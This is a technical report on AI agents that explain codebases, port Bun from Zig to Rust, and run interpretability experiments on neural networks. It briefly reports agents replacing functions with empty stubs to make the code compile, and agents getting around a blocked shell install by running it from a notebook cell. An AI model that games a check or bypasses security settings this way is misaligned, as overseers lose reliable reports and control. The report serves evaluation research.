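| Where a name is defined or used | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| How an algorithm works | 69.8 | 39.7 |
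| Why the developers chose a design | 71.5 | 38.5 |
| How the system's components fit together | 61.8 | 36.5 |
| Where data or control passes through the program | 65.1 | 36.2 |
| Why the code performs as it does | 67.2 | 35.4 |
| All questions | 67.9 | 38.1 |

In both benchmarks, agents scored below average on questions about how components fit together and about data and control flow, whose answers are often spread over several files. Lyu and colleagues found that configuration-driven projects were difficult for the same reason, since much of their behaviour is decided only at runtime. The five models averaged 34.0 on jsonargparse, a library for handling settings, and 42.5 on docker-py, whose logic is easier to find in one place. The differences between question types are smaller than this gap, and some types have few questions, such as data and control flow, with only 15 in SWE-QA-Pro.

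Scores on questions about design reasons are relatively high, even though code often doesn't record why it was written that way. In SWE-QA, they are the highest of all twelve kinds of question. They are slightly above average in the results of Lyu and colleagues, who nonetheless describe these questions as especially challenging. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents do well when comments and documentation state the answer in ordinary language.

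The source of the reference answers may also help to explain this. In both benchmarks, a language model drafted an answer from the code, and human experts checked and revised it. The researchers didn't ask the developers who had made the decision. A high score therefore shows that the agent's explanation resembles one that informed readers found convincing, but the developers may have had a different reason. That difference could matter a lot to a researcher who wants to know why an experiment was coded in a certain way.

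*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from GitHub Discussions, where users ask developers for help, and uses the reply that a maintainer or the person asking had marked as the answer. All the projects date from 2024 or later, which reduces the chance that a model has seen them in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks each reference answer into a checklist of technical facts worth ten points in total, so a fluent answer earns points only for the facts it contains.

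Models' answers were often clear but technically wrong. Yang and colleagues also identify what they call edit bias, in which a model proposes changes to the code before it understands the existing system. In one example, the user only needed to change a setting, but the model proposed rewriting core source code. They attribute a substantial fraction of failures to edit bias. Training that rewards patches for passing tests may contribute to it, though the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

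### Reproducing a published result

In CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2024, an agent gets the code and data from a published paper and has to answer questions about the results. The benchmark's 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the necessary software, work out how to run the code and find the requested values in the output. The best agent at the time solved 21% of these tasks.

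By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%. It had scored only 42% in the benchmark's own harness, and the gain came from switching to Claude Code and correcting grading mistakes. This is strong evidence that agents can get unfamiliar research code running. But an agent can run an analysis and report the result without noticing that the analysis is wrong.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is more demanding because the agent has to write the code itself. It receives one of 20 machine learning papers and may not use the authors' code. Graders score its work against rubrics, which contain 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. The best agent in the original tests, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Those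 models are much weaker than current ones, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can choose a research question of its own.

### Porting half a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026, agents translated its Zig code into Rust, another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, directed the work. He now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model that did most of the translation, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, though others can run the new version and check it themselves.

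Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The agents did not port its C++ code, which makes up about 20% of the program. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner wanted the new version to keep the same structure and behaviour so that his team could still maintain it.

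He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Agents then traced how the program used each field of its data structures to work out how long each piece of memory had to remain available, and recorded their findings in a shared table. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers had their own context windows and saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning.

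None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents worked through them at once. Sumner had told the agents to get the code to compile, which led some to replace troublesome functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject such code, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In all, he used about 50 of these automated workflows over 11 days.

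The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. Bun reports 60,624 tests on Linux, containing about 1.39 million individual checks, and no test was skipped or deleted. Sumner merged the new code once the suite passed on every platform. He also read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but with over a million added lines he had to rely heavily on automated checks. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates the same job would have taken three engineers about a year.

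Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, confirmed this by finding an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of the program. Claude Code's use of the port shows that the code works well enough for heavy daily use, but doesn't prove it correct.

The tests and reviewers still missed 19 known regressions from the port, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, while Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in development builds. The agents translated an `assert` into a `debug_assert!` when the code inside also added a file to a list that Bun needed. This worked during development, but the released version never added the file, which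 broke live reloading for some projects.

Another regression came from unfinished work. The original program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but an agent had written 64 as a temporary value, with a comment that said so, and nobody replaced it. This reduced the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit.

The port required some understanding of how the code behaves. In one case, a reviewing agent noticed that a library would keep using a piece of memory after the function that closed a connection had returned. The new code released that memory too early and would then have released it again. The compiler had accepted the code, so the agent could find the error only by working out how the library and Rust's memory rules would interact.

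But the original code had already settled many of the hard design decisions. The agents had to reproduce the behaviour of each part, and the tests revealed many of their mistakes. They didn't have to decide how Bun should work or explain why its developers had built it that way. Few codebases have tests as thorough as Bun's. In a research project with only a few tests, agents could follow the same procedure and produce a program that runs without errors but computes a different result.

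## How does an agent run experiments on the inside of a neural network?

The agents that ported Bun could read the original code and run its tests. A neural network has no such code or tests, so an agent has to run it on chosen inputs, record the numbers its parts produce, and sometimes change those numbers to see what happens.

### What there is to measure

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside such models, explain why their structure suits experiments. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, and then a series of layers adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. If hₗ is the stream after layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

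hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (output of the attention heads in layer l) + (output of the MLP in layer l)

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the function's outputs by a second matrix. Those outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

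Researchers still study GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, because of its size. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so an agent can record, remove or replace one of these outputs and then run the rest of the model. The agent does this by writing a few lines of Python that call an interpretability library.

### Observing activations

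The easiest thing to read is an attention pattern. The weight that a head at position t gives to position s is

A(t, s) = softmaxₛ(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where q and k are vectors of length d that the head computes from the stream, and the softmax function makes the weights at each position t add up to one. A high weight means that the head takes much of its input from position s. It doesn't show what information the head takes, or whether anything later in the model uses it.

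The logit lens estimates what the model would predict if it stopped early. To make its actual prediction, GPT-2 rescales the final residual stream with a step called layer normalization (LN), then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the stream h after an earlier layer:

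p = softmax(W_U LN(h))

If "Mary" becomes likely only after layer 9, something in that layer has probably copied the name to the final position. But training fits W_U to the last layer's output. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that W_U doesn't decode, so a low probability at an early layer is not evidence that the information is missing.

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as

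h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each α measures how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the αs at zero, so an agent can list the few features that are active on a given word. The SAE doesn't label its features, so any label is a guess based on the texts that activate the feature. The sum also only approximates the original activation.

Attention patterns, the logit lens and SAE features all provide correlational evidence. A head may attend to "Mary" whenever the model answers "Mary", even if the answer doesn't depend on that head. The agent has to intervene on the head to find out whether the answer depends on it.

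### Changing activations

Activation patching, the technique in the example about Paris and Tokyo, replaces a component's activation with one saved from a second, counterfactual prompt. The later layers then recompute, and the effect on the answer "Mary" is

P(Mary | original run) − P(Mary | patched run)

Researchers often measure the difference between the logits of two candidate answers instead, because this isolates the choice between them.

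The counterfactual prompt determines what the patch tests. If the two prompts differ only in the names they contain, a large effect suggests that the component carries information about names. If the counterfactual is a sentence about the weather, the grammar and topic change too, so a large effect is hard to interpret.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but the component may never output zero, and later parts of the model may rely on its usual average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results and instead used the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes only the information that varies between prompts.

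An agent can wrongly conclude that a component doesn't matter because removing it alone has little effect. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do their task after they removed any single MLP other than the first, but not after they removed all the later MLPs together.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

Here v might be an SAE feature, and α sets the strength. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a feature their agent had linked to Spanish language and culture. Given "Hello, my name is", the model normally continued as Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With steering, it continued as Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica. This is causal evidence that the feature can push the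 output towards Spanish. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on this feature to produce Spanish, or that no other feature has the same effect.

### One investigation, step by step

Suppose an agent is investigating how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism by hand. It is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main parts from memory, as a transcript in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. This task is therefore useful for illustrating the method, but it is a poor test of an agent's ability to make discoveries.

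The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. "Head 9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Step | Experiment | Illustrative result | Agent's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the attention of head 9.9 at the final "to" | 0.60 on "Mary", under 0.10 on each "John" | The head copies the first name in the sentence |
| 2 | Change the opening to "When John and Mary went" and read the attention again | 0.60 on "Mary" | The head copies the name that appears only once |
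| 3 | Patch in the head's output from "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", with the other heads held fixed | P(Mary) falls from 0.49 to 0.33 | The head directly supports the answer |
| 4 | Ablate heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, and let later heads recompute | P(Mary) falls from 0.49 to 0.47 | Other heads can take over |
| 5 | With those three ablated, patch each remaining head in turn | Heads that had little effect before now have a large one | These heads are backups |

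Step 2 rules out the first hypothesis without any intervention, because the two hypotheses predict attention to different names. The counterfactual in step 3 keeps the grammar but repeats no name, so nothing in it singles out one answer. Each name should also be a single token, so that every position lines up.

The results of steps 3 and 4 differ because the other heads can react to the patch only in step 4, where they make up for most of the loss. An agent that ran only step 4 might conclude that the three heads were irrelevant. Step 3 is a simple case of path patching, a technique from Wang and colleagues' paper that changes a component's output only along chosen routes through the model.

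Wang and colleagues' real results follow this pattern. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the repeated name in 99.3% of them. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which the researchers call name mover heads, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, and the researchers then identified eight backup heads. They suspect that the backups exist because training randomly disabled parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

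They next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They patched the inputs that determine where the name movers attend, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer this attention away from the repeated name. These four heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The model therefore appears to find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the one that remains.

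If this explanation is right, repeating "Mary" should make the model more likely to get the name wrong, and it does. When the researchers inserted a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

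The full circuit has 26 heads. With every other head ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference, more than the 60% to 80% of behaviour that a circuit typically explains, according to Barez and colleagues. But a high share doesn't show that a circuit is complete, since a smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's score. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the gap was almost as large as the original logit difference, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

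### From labelling neurons to choosing inputs

The first language models that researchers used to automate this work did not run experiments. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed a language model text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and had it describe the neuron in a single pass. If every excerpt was about cars on roads, the model could not test whether the neuron also responded to boats.

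*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) let the agent choose the inputs. It used over 2,000 functions, whose behavior was known in advance, to stand in for parts of a network. Some were mathematical formulas or operations on text, and others imitated neurons that respond to a concept. The agent could run a function on any input but couldn't see how the function worked.

In one transcript, GPT-4 investigated a function that responded to road transport. It first tried six ordinary words, and only "car" scored highly, at 0.98. It then tried other vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "boat" 0.0004 and "train" 0.13. After a final round with motorcycles, helicopters and submarines, it concluded that the function detected ground transport. That is close, but it should have inferred from the low score for "train" that the function responded to road transport specifically.

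In another transcript, GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 on a function whose output fell sharply at around 6. It misread the results and reported that the fall occurred between −6 and 0.

GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested but still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its success rates on two kinds of function show that choosing its own inputs didn't always help.

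| What GPT-4 had to work with | Functions that detect a concept | Functions that relate facts, such as countries to capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Only inputs it chose | 56% | 78% |
| Only ten supplied examples | 89% | 74% |
| The examples, then inputs it chose | 89% | 92% |

The agent tended to start with common words such as "apple" or "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that detects, say, the study of spiders. Supplying ten examples, two of them related to the function, gave the agent a starting point. With those examples, running experiments added 18 percentage points on factual relations and nothing on concepts. These figures are for a 2023 model, but a current agent also needs some clue about the function before it can design a useful test.

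In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues extended the approach to real vision networks with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. Its main tools, listed in a shortened version of its prompt in *AnyBottle* (2026), let the agent retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate images from a description, edit an image, and measure the neuron's response. The prompt recommends small experiments, and in that version the agent must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

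MAIA can edit images, which gives it a visual equivalent of a counterfactual prompt. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, the agent can remove the dog and keep the grass to see which part of the image causes the response. Finding out how the neuron's response affects the network's output would require patching, ablation or steering.

### Finding a feature and explaining it

MAIA starts from a neuron that someone has chosen, but an SAE may have thousands of features in each layer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent therefore uses two subagents. One of them, FeatureFinder, receives groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and runs statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group than in the others. A language model then screens the candidates. For Romance languages, 18 of 2,453 candidates passed.

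FeatureExplainer takes one feature and a proposed description. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the description where the predictions fail. The original description of one Gemma feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature's main trigger was informal French.

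After up to four rounds of revision, the system ranked all the descriptions of each feature on seven measures. A revised description came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as evidence that revision helps, but the comparison favours the revised descriptions because there are more of them. With four revisions and one original of equal quality, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. GPT-4o mini's result is well below that, and Claude's, which comes from only 60 features, is barely above it.

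A test against known answers is more convincing. Other researchers had manually identified four neurons that help a small model close quotation marks in Python code, which took them about a day. FeatureFinder found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so a search for differences between the two would not find it. Finding the other would have required measuring activations at a different point in the model. FeatureFinder also received separate groups of prompts for single and double quotes, so it did not have to work out which distinction to look for.

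In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne began by examining descriptions of 50 Gemma-2-2B features by Delphi, a widely used single-pass tool. They judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were wrong and three were hard to read. The other seven described the texts that activated a feature, even though the feature's main role was to influence the next word.

An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 had tools to address each problem. It could sample weak activations as well as strong ones, write texts to try to refute its own hypothesis, and steer the model. In one case, a feature seemed to detect the word "video", but the agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that the feature actually responded to recorded evidence.

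Across 27 features, however, the agent's descriptions scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for Delphi and 67.6% for human experts. The experts' low score suggests a problem with the scoring. A description scores well if it helps a language model predict when a feature will activate, whether or not it explains what the feature does to the output. The agent could have tested those effects by steering, but it rarely did. Parkhamchuk and Payne think this is because steering didn't raise its score.

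### Annotating a whole computation

An attribution graph is an attempt to show how features work together to produce an answer to a single prompt, which descriptions of individual features don't show. Building one involves replacing each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using a small number of interpretable features. Most nodes in the graph are these features, and each edge is an estimate of how much one node directly increases or decreases another.

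The usual method holds attention patterns fixed while calculating the edges. A graph of the sentence about Mary and John could therefore show that information flowed from "Mary", but not why the name movers attended to that name, which was the central question in Wang and colleagues' investigation.

Researchers read an attribution graph by grouping features with related meanings, which can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated this with GPT-5 mini in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Their system is a fixed pipeline, like Agentless, rather than an agent. The model describes each feature, groups the 50 most influential ones, assigns the rest to groups in batches, and merges or removes groups that aren't useful. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents with nearly 600.

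They tested the pipeline on 100 questions that required an intermediate step. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for instance, a model would have to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. It found a group for the intermediate place in 97 cases. It missed relevant features in two others, and the graph for the last question contained none. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. This is good causal evidence, although the researchers knew in advance what the intermediate step should be.

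The researchers also tried an open-ended search. The pipeline annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, GPT-5.4 picked out ten, and the researchers judged two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B was given an unfinished sentence about a highway that follows "the North" and continued it with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active even though the sentence didn't mention water, and the model later added "of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but the river features may have been active simply because "North Fork" is a common name for rivers. They don't report suppressing those features to test this.

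The pipeline also ignores where in the model and the prompt each feature occurs. On arithmetic questions, its groups were too coarse to reveal structure that researchers already knew about.

### Keeping the model in memory

All of these experiments require a loaded model, and an agent usually needs to run many experiments. *You and Your Research Agent*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the most important tool for such an agent is a notebook. A Jupyter notebook divides a program into cells that run one at a time in a single session, so the agent can load the model in one cell and use it in all the later ones.

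A script normally reloads the model every time it runs. If loading takes several minutes and the script then stops at a misspelled variable, the agent has to correct the script and wait for the model to load again. In a notebook, the model stays in memory, so the agent can correct one cell and continue. Goodfire connected its agent, Scribe, to a notebook through MCP, so the text, errors and images from each cell return to the agent as tool output. The notebook also keeps code, results and comments together, whereas Goodfire found that agents working with scripts tended to leave behind many near-identical files.

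MAIA had to put the code for each experiment inside one function, but its successor, SAIA, can write several blocks of code and reuse variables from earlier experiments (*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, 2025).

Goodfire bases its case on its own experience, not a controlled comparison. A lasting session also has risks. If the agent forgets to remove an ablation, every later measurement will be wrong. Running code through the notebook can also bypass an agent's security settings. Goodfire has seen agents try to install software from the shell, get blocked, and then install it from a notebook cell.

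Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving their agent a notebook but chose fixed tools. The agent already cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and they expected free-form code to cost more. Separate tool calls are also easier for a person to review. Fixed tools seem reasonable for a task that an agent will repeat on thousands of features. A notebook has a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance which experiments the agent will need.

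Most of Goodfire's demonstrations are of that second sort. In one, Scribe looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. In another, it subtracted an image model's activations for frowning faces from those for smiling faces, then added the difference to new images. It also found a direction in the weights of a vision model that researchers could use to remove unwanted memorisation.

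Goodfire could check Scribe's work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, against a known result. It gave Scribe example code, an SAE for the model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biology. The features Scribe returned included feature 2812, which activates on regions that code for ribosomal RNA (rRNA), a component of ribosomes, which make proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in the Evo 2 preprint.

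The match is good evidence that the agent can pick out a meaningful feature from a very open request, although it may have seen the preprint in training. The evidence for the feature itself is correlational, because Scribe's figure only shows where in the genome feature 2812 is active. Testing whether Evo 2 uses the feature to predict DNA would require an intervention.

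## How accurate are agents' explanations of model internals?

To score an agent's explanation of a component, researchers need to know what the component does, but nobody knows this for most parts of a neural network. They can instead compare the agent's explanation with one that human experts have published.

### Six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* uses six circuits from earlier work to test an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1. They include Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, a circuit for the same task in another small model (Pythia-160M), and a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box.

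The agent receives the list of heads and MLPs in a circuit and has to work out what each one does. In each round, it interprets the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests new experiments, which can include patching with prompts it wrote itself. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. A separate call to Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

For comparison, the same model explained each component in a single pass over fixed data: attention patterns, logit lens readings and patching results for ten prompts, with the counterfactual prompts picked at random. GPT-5 judged both systems by matching each explanation to one of the human descriptions for that circuit. Neither system consistently matched the experts, and the agent did about as well as the single pass.

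This scoring is lenient because GPT-5 had only two to seven descriptions to choose from, so a vague explanation could still match the right one. For example, one circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. It has only two descriptions, one for four MLPs and the other for eight attention heads, so GPT-5 could pick the right one from the type of component alone.

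### What agreement with experts can hide

Some of the human labels were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

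The LLaMA-7B circuit has a similar problem. Experts labelled 40 heads as value fetchers, which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Only 12 of them attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of the 500 examples checked. An agent that accurately describes one of the other 28 can lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

The scoring also ignores how the agent reached its answer. While studying head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the agent tried sentences about talking instead of giving, and others about companies instead of people. It concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description does not include this finding, so the agent got no credit for it. In the same explanation, the agent claimed that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had tested. A judge that only matches descriptions has no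 basis for penalising that claim. MechEvalAgent, a system for evaluating interpretability studies, does check the code and data behind the conclusions.

A more serious problem is that Claude could recall much of one published answer. When asked about the circuit for the Mary and John task without being shown any experiments, it listed exactly the right heads for four of the circuit's six groups. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the investigation, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so the researchers could easily have missed the problem. Claude did not recognise the LLaMA-7B circuit, but the mechanism it guessed was broadly similar to the published one.

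To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results for the Mary and John circuit:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

For the logit lens, shuffling meant assigning the probabilities to the wrong tokens. At α = 0 Claude saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed at low noise but fell sharply above α = 0.7, for both the agent and the single pass. The noise should have made little difference if Claude had been reciting from memory, so memory alone can't explain the scores.

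The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.60 of its attention. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps at least 0.18, while the word that receives the shuffled 0.60 gets at least 0.42. That would be misleading in a single prompt, but if the shuffling picks a different word each time, the right name still stands out over ten prompts. Claude may have recovered the pattern this way, or it may have used its memory to fill in what the noise obscured.

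### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

The researchers also propose a measure that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. A head's query and key (QK) weights determine where it attends, and its value and output (OV) weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. The researchers swapped each set separately and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

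distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The distances then give each head a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the rest of its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means the head resembles its own group more than any other. The table shows the average silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads.

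| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John task, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Recalling an object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

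Both systems did better than chance but usually worse than the experts. In four of the five circuits, runs with higher-scoring groups also tended to agree more with the experts' groups (rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74). For Pythia-160M, the correlation was close to zero.

This makes the measure useful for picking the best of several runs when nobody knows the answer. But it tests only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get a high score. Even the experts' groups score at most 0.21, perhaps because heads in different layers receive different inputs and so can't simply be swapped.

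### Circuits with known programs

Another way to avoid the memory problem is to use circuits that nobody has written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers that each carry out a known program. At each position, one of the programs outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler turned each program into a transformer, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each step in a known component. The models and programs were already public, but an agent is much less likely to have memorised them than a famous circuit.

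The circuits contain 163 components in total, each with a written description and one of five role tags. Indicators detect a property of a token, mappers transform the value at one position, and combiners merge several signals. Aggregators summarise many positions, and routers move content from one position to another.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, with a limit of three hypotheses. It sees the list of tags only after it has studied every component, so the tags can't shape its hypotheses.

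| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Quality of descriptions | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Every score runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions and the accounts of the task, and the lower score counted. Their judgements agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

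The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing also scores well. Always answering "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 0.44. In this benchmark, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP has one of the other three tags. The agent knows which type of component it is studying, so without running an experiment it could call every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, and be right for 104 components, or 0.64. Claude's best score of 0.79 is 15 points above this, and Qwen's is only 3 points above.

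Agents can also identify a model's whole task correctly without looking inside the model, because they receive five examples of its inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, which used the same Claude model as HyVE but not its fixed procedure. Claude Code's descriptions of the tasks matched HyVE's accuracy of 0.767, but it intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded that model.

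The descriptions of individual components are therefore the best evidence of understanding, and the highest score for these was 0.59. Testing hypotheses helped Gemini and Claude somewhat. Without that stage, description scores fell from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude, but hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. The earlier study's agent did not clearly benefit from its experiments, possibly because component roles in well-known circuits are easier to recall or guess.

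### Where the investigation breaks down

The stronger models rarely made mistakes when forming hypotheses. For 17 sampled components, Khan and colleagues rated from 0 to 2 how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 each averaged 1.94. Qwen averaged 1.41 because it often added details it had not observed.

More problems arose in the tests. In the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, an attention head averages a signal over all earlier positions. One agent wrongly claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens. One plan for testing the head was to ablate it and check whether the output changed. This can show that the head matters, but the output would change whether the head attended evenly or favoured the "x" tokens. An agent could distinguish the two by reading the attention pattern.

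Two human raters also scored the test plans from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 did best with 1.71, followed by Gemini with 1.41, Claude with 1.24 and Qwen with 0.71. The raters often disagreed, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.4 gained little from its better plans, because almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were less likely to settle the question. Many of the coding errors were simple ones, such as arrays of the wrong shape or misused library functions, and better tools could probably prevent some of them.

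### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. It has a circuit for sums of the form A + B + C that researchers first described after the agents' reported training cutoff. Of the ten components chosen for the test, five are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the final position. Four others are traps because the logit lens finds signs of the answer in them, but removing any one barely affects the model's accuracy.

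| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on head 16.1 shows why hypotheses are worth testing. The head attended mostly to the number C, so Claude first supposed that it was the main head carrying C. But removing it did not lower accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, and removed it together with two other heads that carry C. Accuracy fell well below the level with only those two removed. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with the two heads removed and 12% with all three removed.

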